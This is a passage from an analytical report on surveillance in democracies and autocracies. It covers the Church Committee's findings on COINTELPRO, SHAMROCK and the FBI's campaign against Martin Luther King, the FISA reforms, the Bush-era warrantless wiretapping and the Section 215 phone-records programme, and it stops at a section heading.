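Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, shows how surveillance can be abused when nothing outside the ruling party limits it. The authorities combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to identify people they considered suspicious, and they detained vast numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. Ordinary religious practice could be enough to attract suspicion. Every step of this was abuse by the definitions used here. Detainees had no independent court to appeal to, local newspapers could not report what was happening, and residents could not vote the ruling party out.

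How much democracies use digital repression may depend on who leads them. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint, compares regimes using expert ratings from the Digital Society Project. Closed regimes relied heavily on surveillance, manipulation of public debate and internet shutdowns. Democracies had more capacity for digital repression but generally held back. Under illiberal leaders, however, their patterns of repression resembled those of autocracies.

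The first half of this finding is among the better evidence for democratic restraint, because it suggests that democracies hold back from things they could do. The second half makes that restraint look fragile. Both need some caution, because the preprint's index combines surveillance with censorship and other kinds of digital repression. Democracies under illiberal leaders could therefore resemble autocracies overall on the index without spying on their citizens as much. Experts may also assume the worst about a leader they already consider illiberal, especially when rating secret activity.

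It is also hard to tell whether abuse results from illiberal leaders themselves or from the loss of checks, since these leaders often attack courts and the press. The difference matters because courts and legislatures that keep their power can constrain even a leader who wants to spy on opponents. If restraint depends on the leader's own values, it may last only until the next election.

### When the regime changes

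A surveillance system can outlast the government that bought it, and sometimes the type of regime too. Nord and colleagues report that the number of liberal democracies fell from a peak of 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. At least 14 of those 45 countries, nearly a third, were therefore no longer liberal democracies 16 years later. The number is higher if any of the 31 were not liberal democracies in 2009.

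These labels can quickly go out of date. Of the four liberal democracies that reportedly targeted critics with spyware, V-Dem still classed only Spain as liberal at the end of 2025. It classed Botswana, Greece and Israel as electoral democracies. As in Mauritius, the spying may itself have been part of the decline. The finding that liberal democracies rarely do this is less reassuring if those that do tend to lose the label.

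The United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, and V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline of this size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

For surveillance, the component ratings matter more than the overall democracy score. Between 2023 and 2025, V-Dem's rating for oversight of the American executive fell from 3.2 to 1.4 out of 4, and its rating for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3. In V-Dem's terms, Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive. President Trump also fired the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of about 17 agencies. The rating for constraints from the courts fell much less, from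 0.90 to 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 1. The steady scores for American elections still reflect the 2024 vote, because V-Dem rates elections only in election years.

More recent evidence gives little sign of a quick recovery. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) for July to October rated one aspect of American democracy "stable", five "under pressure" and two of "serious concern".

Countries can also become more democratic. V-Dem counts Brazil and Poland among those that have begun to reverse a decline, though only 18 countries were becoming more democratic in 2025, while 44 were becoming less so. A change in either direction can happen faster than a state replaces its cameras and databases, so an elected government with no wish to spy on its critics may build the system that a less scrupulous successor uses against them.

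## What did American agencies do before there was outside oversight?

From the 1940s to the early 1970s, American intelligence agencies opened citizens' letters, copied their telegrams and kept files on their politics. The FBI also set out to ruin some of them. Much of this was illegal, and nearly all of it was secret. No court or committee outside the agencies regularly checked what they did.

Most of what the public knows about what American agencies did before outside oversight comes from a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* lists senior Republicans among the committee's members, including Barry Goldwater, the party's 1964 presidential candidate. The Church Committee published its findings on domestic spying in the second volume of its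 final report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). It worked largely from the agencies' own files, so its counts do not rest on the word of the victims. The counts are probably too low, because the FBI kept records of some of its burglaries outside its normal filing system so that officials could destroy them later.

### The programmes

| Programme | Agency | Years | What the agency did, by the committee's count |
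|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | FBI | 1956–1971 | Approved 2,370 actions to disrupt groups or discredit people |
| Mail opening | CIA | 1953–1973 | Opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters, and indexed about 1.5 million names |
| Mail opening | FBI | 1940–1966 | Opened and photographed at least 130,000 letters |
| Operation CHAOS | CIA | 1967–1973 | Indexed some 300,000 people, with files on about 7,200 Americans and over 100 groups |
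| SHAMROCK | NSA | 1945–1975 | Obtained millions of private telegrams |
| MINARET | NSA | 1967–1973 | Put about 1,200 Americans on watch lists |
| Surveillance of civilians | Army | Mid-1960s–1971 | Kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans |

SHAMROCK was the closest of these to modern bulk collection. Three telegraph companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and its military predecessors copies of international telegrams without a warrant. By the 1960s some copies came on magnetic tape, which a computer could search for names. In the programme's last years, analysts picked out about 150,000 messages a month to read. The companies feared prosecution from the start. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that the Truman administration would protect them. They asked for the same assurance in 1949, and the committee found no sign that they did so later.

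In a program called MINARET, the NSA searched the international messages it intercepted for the names of particular Americans. The FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and other agencies supplied the names, at first because officials wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. No judge approved any of the names. The NSA left its name off the resulting reports to hide their source. The list included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Frank Church, according to an internal NSA history declassified in 2013.

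Operation CHAOS started with the same suspicion. President Johnson wanted proof that foreigners were directing the antiwar movement, and in 1967 the CIA set up an office to find it. The CIA repeatedly reported finding very little, but neither Johnson nor Nixon accepted this answer. The office kept widening its search, because finding no foreign control could always mean that nobody had looked hard enough. The 1947 law that created the CIA denies it any "internal security functions", and the agency's director, Richard Helms, warned the White House in 1969 that a paper covering American students was outside its charter. The Rockefeller Commission's *Report to the President*, from a separate inquiry led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, also concluded that parts of CHAOS exceeded the CIA's legal authority.

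The CIA's mail opening had even less legal basis. Federal law made it a crime to open first-class mail without a warrant, and CIA officials knew this. Most of the letters they opened were passing through New York on their way to or from the Soviet Union. Church said that the CIA's files held letters to or from Richard Nixon, Hubert Humphrey, Edward Kennedy and Church himself. The agency's own inspectors concluded in 1969 that the project was producing little useful intelligence, but the CIA continued it for four more years.

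The Army began watching civilians in earnest after the riots of the mid-1960s, when its commanders expected to send troops into American cities and wanted advance warning of unrest. No law directed them to collect political files, and they collected far more than they needed to plan for a riot. Army agents infiltrated a coalition of church youth groups in Colorado and watched welfare mothers protest in Milwaukee. In Washington, they attended a Halloween party for schoolchildren because they thought a local dissident might be there.

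The FBI's COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", went beyond collecting information. The staff study in the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls the name a misnomer for domestic covert action. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, started the program in 1956 to break up the Communist Party, then extended it to the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and the "New Left" in 1968. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people fired and spread false rumours that loyal members were informers. In 1969 the Chicago office wrote to the leader of a violent street gang, claiming that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, in the hope that he would retaliate.

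Some targets were dangerous. Klansmen murdered people, and some Panthers shot at police. But the FBI's categories were so loose that they also covered many people who had done nothing violent. The official who supervised the New Left programme told the Church Committee that nobody had strictly defined "New Left" and that it was more or less an attitude. The committee found that the programme had three purposes: to protect national security, to prevent violence and to maintain "the existing social and political order". The last is not a proper purpose for a police force in a democracy, since citizens are entitled to try to change that order.

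The FBI's ordinary investigations were much larger than COINTELPRO. FBI headquarters held over 500,000 domestic intelligence files and opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone. The Church Committee found that the agencies had investigated many people they did not suspect of any crime. The FBI, for example, investigated the NAACP, a major civil rights organisation, for about 25 years to see whether it had communist connections, even though an early report had said that it tended to avoid communists.

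### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI's treatment of Martin Luther King Jr. shows how an investigation with a stated security purpose could turn into an attempt to destroy a political leader. In October 1962 the FBI opened an inquiry into communist influence on King and his organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference. Its main concern was Stanley Levison, a close adviser who, the FBI believed, had secretly financed the Communist Party. Given that belief, the inquiry was not absurd.

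In August 1963 the FBI's intelligence division reported that the Communist Party had had little success in influencing the civil rights movement. Hoover, the FBI's director, scornfully rejected the report. A few days later King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech at the March on Washington, and William Sullivan, who ran the division, reversed his position and described King as the most dangerous black leader in the country. Sullivan had no new evidence about communists, but Hoover was angry about the first report.

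In October 1963, Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr.'s home and offices. He asked for a review after 30 days, but it never happened, and the tap on the Atlanta office remained until 1966. In December 1963, FBI officials met all day to discuss how to "neutralize" King. They then hid microphones in more than a dozen of his hotel rooms without asking Kennedy, relying on an old Justice Department memo about national security. The microphones picked up evidence of extramarital affairs, which the officials wanted even though it had nothing to do with communism.

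The FBI offered the material to journalists and briefed church leaders, members of Congress and universities that were thinking of honouring King. In November 1964, weeks before he received the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI mailed him a tape recording with an anonymous letter saying there was only one thing left for him to do. King and his advisers understood the letter to be urging him to kill himself.

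The surveillance also helped President Johnson manage his own party's politics. At the Democratic convention of August 1964, a mostly black delegation from Mississippi challenged the state's all-white delegation for its seats, and Johnson wanted to contain the fight. FBI agents in Atlantic City tapped King's hotel room and sent the White House a stream of reports on the challengers' plans.

The FBI told the committee that it had never had evidence that King was a communist. It still put his organisation, which preached nonviolence, on its list of black nationalist "hate groups" in 1967. In 1969, a year after King's murder, officials were still discussing how to brief members of Congress against making his birthday a holiday.

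### Why elections, courts and Congress did not stop it

The White House changed parties after the elections of 1952, 1960 and 1968, but most voters knew nothing about the spying, and it continued each time. The presidents who knew about parts of it had little reason to object, because the agencies gave them information they wanted. According to the Church Committee, Eisenhower received reports on the social contacts of Eleanor Roosevelt and a Supreme Court justice with foreign officials. Johnson had the FBI check its files for information on Goldwater's campaign staff, and Nixon received political gossip from his wiretaps. This is a problem for the theory that competition between parties restrains repression, because a president can secretly use the police to make losing office less likely.

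Senior officials often avoided learning the details. J. Edward Day, Kennedy's postmaster general, testified that when CIA officials came to tell him about a secret mail project, he told them he would rather not know. Several attorneys general received hints about the disruption of communists and the Klan but asked little about the methods. The committee found no sign that Hoover told any of them about the programmes against black nationalists and the New Left.

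Congress funded all of it. Hoover described some of the early COINTELPRO work to a House appropriations subcommittee in closed session, and its members did not object. In 1956, the Senate debated a joint committee to oversee the CIA. Leverett Saltonstall, one of the few senators the agency briefed, said that CIA officials were willing to talk but senators were reluctant to ask, and that there were subjects he personally would rather not know about. The Senate rejected the proposal 59 to 27. Some members were probably afraid of Hoover's files, but many thought that a loyal legislator should leave spies alone.

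Courts could rule only on cases brought to them, but the agencies did not ask for warrants, and people who did not know about a wiretap could not sue over it. In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government needs a warrant to wiretap purely domestic groups on security grounds. But a week later, in *Laird v. Tatum*, it threw out a lawsuit against the Army's surveillance by five votes to four, because the plaintiffs could not point to any specific harm. One of the five was William Rehnquist, who had defended the Army's programme before Congress as a Justice Department official. Under that ruling, even people who knew the Army had been watching them could be unable to get a court to decide whether the surveillance was legal.

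Any of the telegraph companies could also have refused to help without a court order, which would have brought SHAMROCK before a judge. But their executives had patriotic reasons to help and nothing to gain from a fight with the Pentagon.

The strong claim about democratic restraint is hard to defend by saying that the United States was not really a democracy at the time. Southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, but CHAOS, MINARET and the COINTELPRO campaigns against black nationalists and the New Left all began after 1965, and the Army's surveillance peaked in the late 1960s. By then the country had nearly universal suffrage, contested elections, independent courts and a press that was free to attack the president over Vietnam. For most citizens it was a working democracy throughout, and the abuse lasted partly for that reason, because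 Hoover was popular and the targets were mainly communists, black activists and antiwar protesters, many of whom the majority disliked or feared.

The American record alone is therefore enough to refute the strong claim. The weaker claim, that a democracy does less harm than an autocracy with the same tools, is better supported. The FBI kept a list of people to arrest in a national emergency, which at one point had at least 26,000 names, but it never carried out the arrests. King went on organising, publishing and winning votes in Congress while the FBI was trying to destroy him.

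### How it came out

*Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019), from Boise State University, begins its account of the Church Committee with a major newspaper exposé published at the end of 1974. By then, people with no official duty to investigate had been making smaller disclosures for almost five years.

Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, first described the Army's surveillance of civilians in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970. He then found dozens of other former agents who were willing to talk. Senator Sam Ervin held hearings the next year. The Army ended the programme and ordered its units to destroy the files, but some copies survived.

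On March 8, 1971, eight antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took about a thousand documents, which they began mailing to newspapers and members of Congress. Attorney General John Mitchell asked editors not to publish them, but the *Washington Post* did. One memo recommended more interviews with dissenters, to convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another document carried the unexplained word COINTELPRO. Hoover formally ended COINTELPRO within two months, citing security, but left agents free to propose similar actions case by case. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, saw the word and sued for the files under the Freedom of Information Act. He obtained the first files in December 1973.

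The press did not always play this part. In 1964, several journalists learned that the FBI was offering recordings of King. They declined to use the material, but they did not report that the FBI was trying to smear him. Reporters depended on the FBI for stories, and few editors then saw it as something to investigate.

The Watergate scandal began with a burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters in 1972 and ended with Nixon's resignation in August 1974. It made claims of official lawbreaking easy to believe and brought out more of them. In 1973 the CIA's new director, James Schlesinger, learned that the agency had helped one of the burglars with an earlier break-in, and he ordered employees to report anything else that might have broken the law. Their answers ran to almost 700 pages. Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* learned of some of these activities, and on December 22, 1974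 he reported that the CIA had run a huge illegal operation against the antiwar movement. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to open the inquiry that Church would lead.

Unlike Pyle, the burglars and Hersh, the committee could demand files and question officials under oath. This made the most difference with the NSA, because very few people knew about SHAMROCK and none of them had made it public in thirty years. The Pentagon ended the programme in May 1975, as the investigators were getting close to it. In a television interview in August, which the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) reprints in part, Church warned that the technology could make "tyranny total in America". He wanted the law and "proper supervision" to prevent that. In November he described SHAMROCK in open session over the Ford administration's objections, and over the next few years Congress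 and the Justice Department wrote the first serious legal and supervisory rules.

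## Did the American reforms of the 1970s hold?

The reforms held up better against political spying than against bulk collection. Nobody has shown that an American agency ran anything on the scale of COINTELPRO in the decades that followed, and the largest programmes later revealed were aimed mainly at foreign terrorism. But after September 11, 2001, the president secretly ordered surveillance that the 1970s laws appeared to forbid. A secret court then approved parts of it, and Congress later wrote other parts into law. The public learned of the surveillance mostly through leaks.

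### The new rules

The courts acted first. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as the Keith decision after the trial judge, the Supreme Court required warrants for security wiretaps on domestic groups. Wiretaps that the attorney general had approved without a warrant had picked up the calls of a man charged with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The justices accepted that domestic violence could threaten the country, but they held that the officials investigating a suspect should not also decide whether his privacy must give way. They left open whether the president needed a warrant to wiretap foreign powers and their agents.

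Congress dealt with its own reluctance to ask questions by setting up permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. A 1980 law told the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". The committees do most of their work in private, and the rules of each chamber forbid members who object to a secret programme from describing it to the public.

In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), largely to fill the gap left by the Keith decision. An agency that wanted to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence now had to persuade a judge that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. The judge could not treat an American as either solely because of speech or protest that the First Amendment protects. The act made wiretapping outside the law a crime. After a declaration of war, the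 government could wiretap without a judge's approval for no more than 15 days.

FISA cases go to a special court of ordinary federal judges, chosen for this duty by the chief justice. The court meets in secret and for decades normally heard only the government's side. In its first twenty years it approved more than 10,000 applications and refused almost none. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the judges were too deferential or government lawyers dropped weak cases before the judges saw them.

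FISA left most spying abroad to the president. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, sets the rules for it, including what agencies may do with Americans' messages they collect overseas. No judge has to approve each foreign target, and a president can rewrite the order without Congress, as George W. Bush did in 2008.

### The FBI's guidelines

The FBI has never had a charter from Congress setting out what it may investigate. When Congress considered writing one after the Church Committee's inquiry, Attorney General Edward Levi issued his own guidelines in April 1976, partly to make a law unnecessary. Levi required more evidence for more intrusive methods, as Berman explains in *Domestic Intelligence*, a 2011 study for the Brennan Center for Justice. An allegation of planned political violence was enough for a preliminary investigation, in which agents could read records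 and question existing informants for up to 90 days. Agents could plant new informants in a group only during a full investigation, which required permission from FBI headquarters and "specific and articulable facts" that pointed to violence and a federal crime.

Domestic security investigations fell from 21,414 in July 1973 to 4,868 in March 1976. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2005) presents this as an effect of Levi's rules, but the rules took effect in April 1976, after the decline. Hoover's death in 1972 and the public inquiries that followed are more likely causes. Levi's rules probably deserve more credit for the further decline over the next few years. By 1982, only a few dozen cases remained, according to Berman.

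The best-known lapse before 2001 concerned the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador (CISPES), an American group that opposed Reagan's policy in Central America. An informant told the FBI that the group was involved in international terrorism. In 1983 the FBI opened an investigation under its separate guidelines for foreign threats, and headquarters told field offices to investigate each of the group's roughly 180 chapters. Agents found nothing to support the informant's story and closed the case in 1985. The public learned of the investigation in 1988, after a legal advocacy group obtained the files under the Freedom of Information Act. An internal inquiry then found 31 violations of the guidelines, and the FBI disciplined several agents.

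The CISPES case started much like the FBI's old investigations, but it lasted about two years, compared with 25 for the NAACP case. It is harder to tell how unusual the CISPES case was. Congress's auditors later found that the FBI had monitored activities protected by the First Amendment in about 11.5% of international terrorism cases from 1982 to 1988. They did not have access to the full files, so they could not judge how much of this monitoring was improper.

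Later attorneys general kept Levi's basic structure but loosened the requirements.

| Guidelines | Evidence for a full investigation of a political group | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Levi, 1976 | Specific facts pointing to violence and a federal crime | Headquarters had to approve |
| Smith, 1983 | A "reasonable indication" of violence and a federal crime | Agents could collect information on a group's members, finances and goals |
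| Ashcroft, 2002 | Much the same as in 1983 | Agents could attend public political and religious events without any suspicion, and field offices could approve full investigations |
| Mukasey, 2008 | Much the same as in 2002 | Agents could carry out "assessments" with no factual basis |

The assessments were the biggest change. An agent who wondered whether extremists attended a particular mosque could now send in an informant, question worshippers under a false identity and watch the building indefinitely, all without evidence against anyone there. Attorney General Michael Mukasey's guidelines did not require a supervisor's approval for this. The FBI's internal manual restored some approvals and time limits, but Berman notes that the FBI can change the manual more easily than the guidelines and that the public version leaves out some of the most important rules.

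The Justice Department explained that the FBI had asked it to combine three overlapping sets of guidelines. *New FBI Powers* (2008), a commentary from the Washington Institute, a think tank, called the changes a necessary step for counterterrorism. The argument for looser rules is serious, because agents who must wait for evidence of a crime may miss a plot that nobody has reported. FBI agents had made the same complaint about Levi's rules in the 1970s.

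But the FBI was already misusing the powers it had. Berman cites the Justice Department's inspector general, who found that between 2001 and 2006 the FBI investigated antiwar and environmental activists without enough evidence and treated possible trespassing and vandalism as terrorism. From 2003 to 2007 it also used false claims of urgency to obtain thousands of phone records, including those of reporters.

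A president can also direct the FBI's attention without changing the guidelines. In September 2025 President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-7, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025). It cites the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and other attacks, and calls for investigations of the networks, organisations and funders behind political violence. The advocacy group Defending Rights & Dissent argues in its briefing *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026) that the memorandum treats left-wing speech as a precursor to terrorism. Jindia and Benavidez make similar criticisms in *Enemies of the State* (2026), but say that NSPM-7 coordinates the government's existing powers rather than adding new ones. If they are right, those powers were already broad enough for a campaign that Levi's rules might have stopped.

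### The programme outside the law

The FBI's guidelines loosened over decades and mostly in public, but the president set FISA's limits aside within weeks of September 11. The main public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies. They interviewed about 200 people, but several central figures declined or did not reply to interview requests.

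After the attacks, CIA director George Tenet asked NSA director Michael Hayden whether the NSA could do more. Hayden said it could not under its existing powers. When asked what he would do with greater powers, he listed what would be useful and technically possible, and this list became the basis of the programme. President Bush signed the first order in October 2001.

The programme, code-named Stellar Wind, collected telephone metadata, internet metadata and the content of communications, according to a declassified document in The Black Vault's *Department of Justice Collection Activities Authorized by President George W. Bush*. It allowed the NSA to intercept calls and emails into and out of the United States without a warrant if the agency had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The NSA gathered both kinds of metadata in bulk.

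Bush had to renew the order about every 45 days. Before each renewal, intelligence analysts wrote a memo on the terrorist threat, at first without knowing what it was for. Tenet's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, first supplied by a senior White House official, that recommended the president authorise the surveillance. Officials came to call these the "scary memos", and no intelligence chief ever refused to sign one. The frequent deadlines did little to restrain the programme, because everyone who decided on renewal worked for the president.

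The legal theory came from John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The programme had already started when he wrote his first opinion directly about it, dated November 2, 2001. Yoo argued that the constitution gives the president, as commander in chief, a power to gather intelligence for national defence that Congress can't take away. He concluded that FISA was unconstitutional to the extent that it prohibited the programme. He described FISA as a "safe harbor", a procedure the president could use but didn't have to. He also argued that the searches were reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, because no government interest is more important than national security.

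Yoo left out two obvious objections. FISA's 15-day exception after a declaration of war suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and meant the law to apply then. He also didn't mention the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that presidential power is at its lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress, and later lawyers treat his opinion as the leading guide. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, had no chance to raise these points because the White House never told him about the programme.

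The president personally decided who else outside the operation could know. Until May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had clearance: Yoo, Attorney General John Ashcroft and James Baker, the department's top intelligence lawyer. Baker found out only because he noticed strange wording in an ordinary surveillance application, according to TheBlaze's *Classified report reveals how a government lawyer discovered a secret NSA surveillance* (2015). He brought the matter to the secret court's presiding judge. From January 2002 until January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the court who knew about the programme.

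The White House briefed the two senior members of each intelligence committee on the programme in October 2001. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in the many congressional briefings ever suggested stopping it. But the conditions of the briefings made it difficult to object. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote a letter to Vice President Cheney and put a copy in a safe. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff and felt unable to evaluate what he had heard.

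### The confrontation of March 2004

The first effective challenge came from the president's own appointees. After Yoo left in 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith reviewed his opinions and found that they did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing, and so could not show that those activities were legal. Goldsmith and Philbin persuaded James Comey, the new deputy attorney general. On March 4, 2004, a week before the order was due to expire, Ashcroft agreed too. Later that day he fell seriously ill, and Comey took over his duties.

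Cheney warned Comey on March 9 that refusing to approve the programme would risk thousands of lives, but Comey would not approve it unchanged. The next evening the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the order for him to sign. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin were already there. Ashcroft repeated his legal concerns and said that Comey was now the attorney general, not him. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes.

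Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. In the new order he asserted that his powers as commander in chief overrode FISA. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. On March 12 Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone. Comey thought the president had not known the full extent of the department's objections. Five days later Bush agreed to change or stop the activities that the department considered illegal.

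Mueller and the lawyers acted independently, and their threat to resign probably worked because so many senior departures in an election year would have been hard to explain. But this was not oversight as defined here, because they all worked for the president. The threat also achieved less than it might seem. According to documents released later, the dispute was mainly about the bulk collection of internet metadata, and in July 2004 the secret court's presiding judge allowed the NSA to resume that collection under FISA.

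### From secret orders to public law

The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Bush confirmed that part of the programme and defended it. In 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled it illegal, but an appeals court threw out the case the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. People who objected to the Army's surveillance had lost in *Laird v. Tatum* for a similar reason 35 years earlier.

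In January 2007 the administration put the wiretapping under orders from the secret court, and Bush let his last order expire. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one, the FISA Amendments Act, in July 2008. A provision of the 2008 act, now known as Section 702, let the NSA collect foreigners' communications inside the United States without individual warrants. The inspectors general concluded that the act gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush's wiretapping orders had. The act also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help, and nobody was prosecuted for violating FISA.

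The programme also seems to have been less useful than its defenders claimed. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* (2015) describes two internal FBI reviews. The first found that 1.2% of a sample of leads from 2001 to 2004 had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist or developing an informant. The second looked at wiretap leads from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none that had helped counterterrorism work. Mueller said he would not dismiss a programme because of its percentage of hits, which is reasonable when one hit could prevent a massacre. But the inspectors general concluded that the programme generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

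The NSA's own inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. That is some evidence that officials used the programme to look for terrorists and not the president's opponents, though an internal finding should count for less than an outsider's.

### Everyone's phone records

In 2006, the government moved its collection of telephone metadata under the secret court's authority. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law passed after September 11, allowed the FBI to obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's call records were relevant, because terrorists' calls were hidden among them and analysts needed the full set to find them. Most readers would have taken "relevant" to mean the records of a suspect or of a company he had dealt with, but the court accepted the government's argument. Phone companies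 began sending the NSA records of their customers' calls every day, including calls within the United States.

The court allowed analysts to search for a number only if they had a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it was linked to terrorism. They could then look at the numbers it had been in contact with, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone has 100 contacts and none overlap, a single starting number leads to a million phones.

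The NSA broke these rules for nearly three years before telling the court. Every day it checked incoming records against a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the court's standard. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguards had never worked effectively, and for several months he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search. The court was therefore willing to restrict the NSA, but it had relied on the agency to report its own violations.

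Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 without the public knowing how the court had interpreted it. Some members knew, including Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee. He warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was reading the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong, but the same rules kept him from saying so.

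Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret files. One of the first the *Guardian* published was a court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Others described the collection of messages from American internet companies under Section 702, the tapping of links between Google's and Yahoo's foreign data centres, and spying on allied leaders. Officials said the leaks badly damaged legitimate intelligence work, and many of the files did concern the kind of foreign spying that most governments accept. The phone records, however, came mostly from Americans whom nobody suspected of anything.

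The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the programme in January 2014 and concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise it. Medine (2014), who chaired the board, describes it in *Statement of David Medine* as an independent agency within the executive branch that balances counterterrorism with civil liberties. Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* (2014) quotes the majority as writing that the government's theory made "essentially all telephone records" relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations, which would mean that the word "relevant" in the law limited almost nothing.

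The board also examined the cases that the government offered as successes and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The programme had arguably identified one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. The board also rejected the claim that such a programme would have prevented the September 11 attacks.

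In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union could bring this case because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order proved that the NSA had its records. Without Snowden's leak, it would probably have lost for the same reason as the plaintiffs in Detroit. The judges did not order the collection to stop, because Congress was already debating the law.

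Section 215's expanded powers were also due to expire on June 1, 2015 unless Congress renewed them, so supporters of the programme could not win by delaying. The powers lapsed briefly, and on June 2 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 and several related powers. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need a court order to obtain those within two steps of a particular number. The act also allowed the secret court to hear from outside lawyers and required the government to publish or summarise its important opinions. The NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk that November.

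Under the replacement programme, the NSA still obtained about 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting all the records it had collected under the new law because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It shut the programme down early in 2019. The oversight board later reported that the programme had cost about $100 million and had twice produced information that the FBI did not already have, which in one case led to an investigation. The legal power expired in March 2020.

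### Did oversight legalise the abuse?

Critics of the reforms can point out that when officials went beyond the rules, the rules often changed to allow what they were doing. The secret court gave a new legal basis to each part of Bush's programme, and in 2008 Congress allowed broader collection than his wiretapping orders had. The FBI's guidelines came to permit informants in cases where Levi would have required evidence of a crime. On this view, oversight made surveillance harder to challenge by adding judges' approval and protecting the companies that helped.

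The best reply compares these programmes with the ones they replaced. The NSA's watch lists in the 1960s included Martin Luther King and a sitting senator. The rules for the phone-records programme limited searches to suspected terrorist links, and when the NSA broke those rules, the evidence suggests carelessness or confusion rather than a hunt for dissidents. In 2013 the agency's inspector general told Congress of 12 confirmed cases of intentional misuse of the NSA's surveillance powers in the previous ten years, several of them involving employees spying on romantic partners. The real number is probably higher, but even ten times as many such cases would fall far short of a government programme against its critics.

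I find the second reading more convincing about political spying by the NSA. It fits the FBI less well, since its agents were still investigating peaceful activists after 2001. The first reading is more convincing about bulk collection. Congress and the courts limited how officials could use the data but for years accepted that the government could gather it. Those limits are valuable, but they depend on the people who hold the data to follow them and report their own mistakes.

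The claim that the programmes were "correctable" also needs qualifying. The secret court and the intelligence committees knew about the collection of phone records for seven years and let it continue. It ended about two and a half years after the public learned of it.

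## What limited the FBI's searches of Americans' messages?

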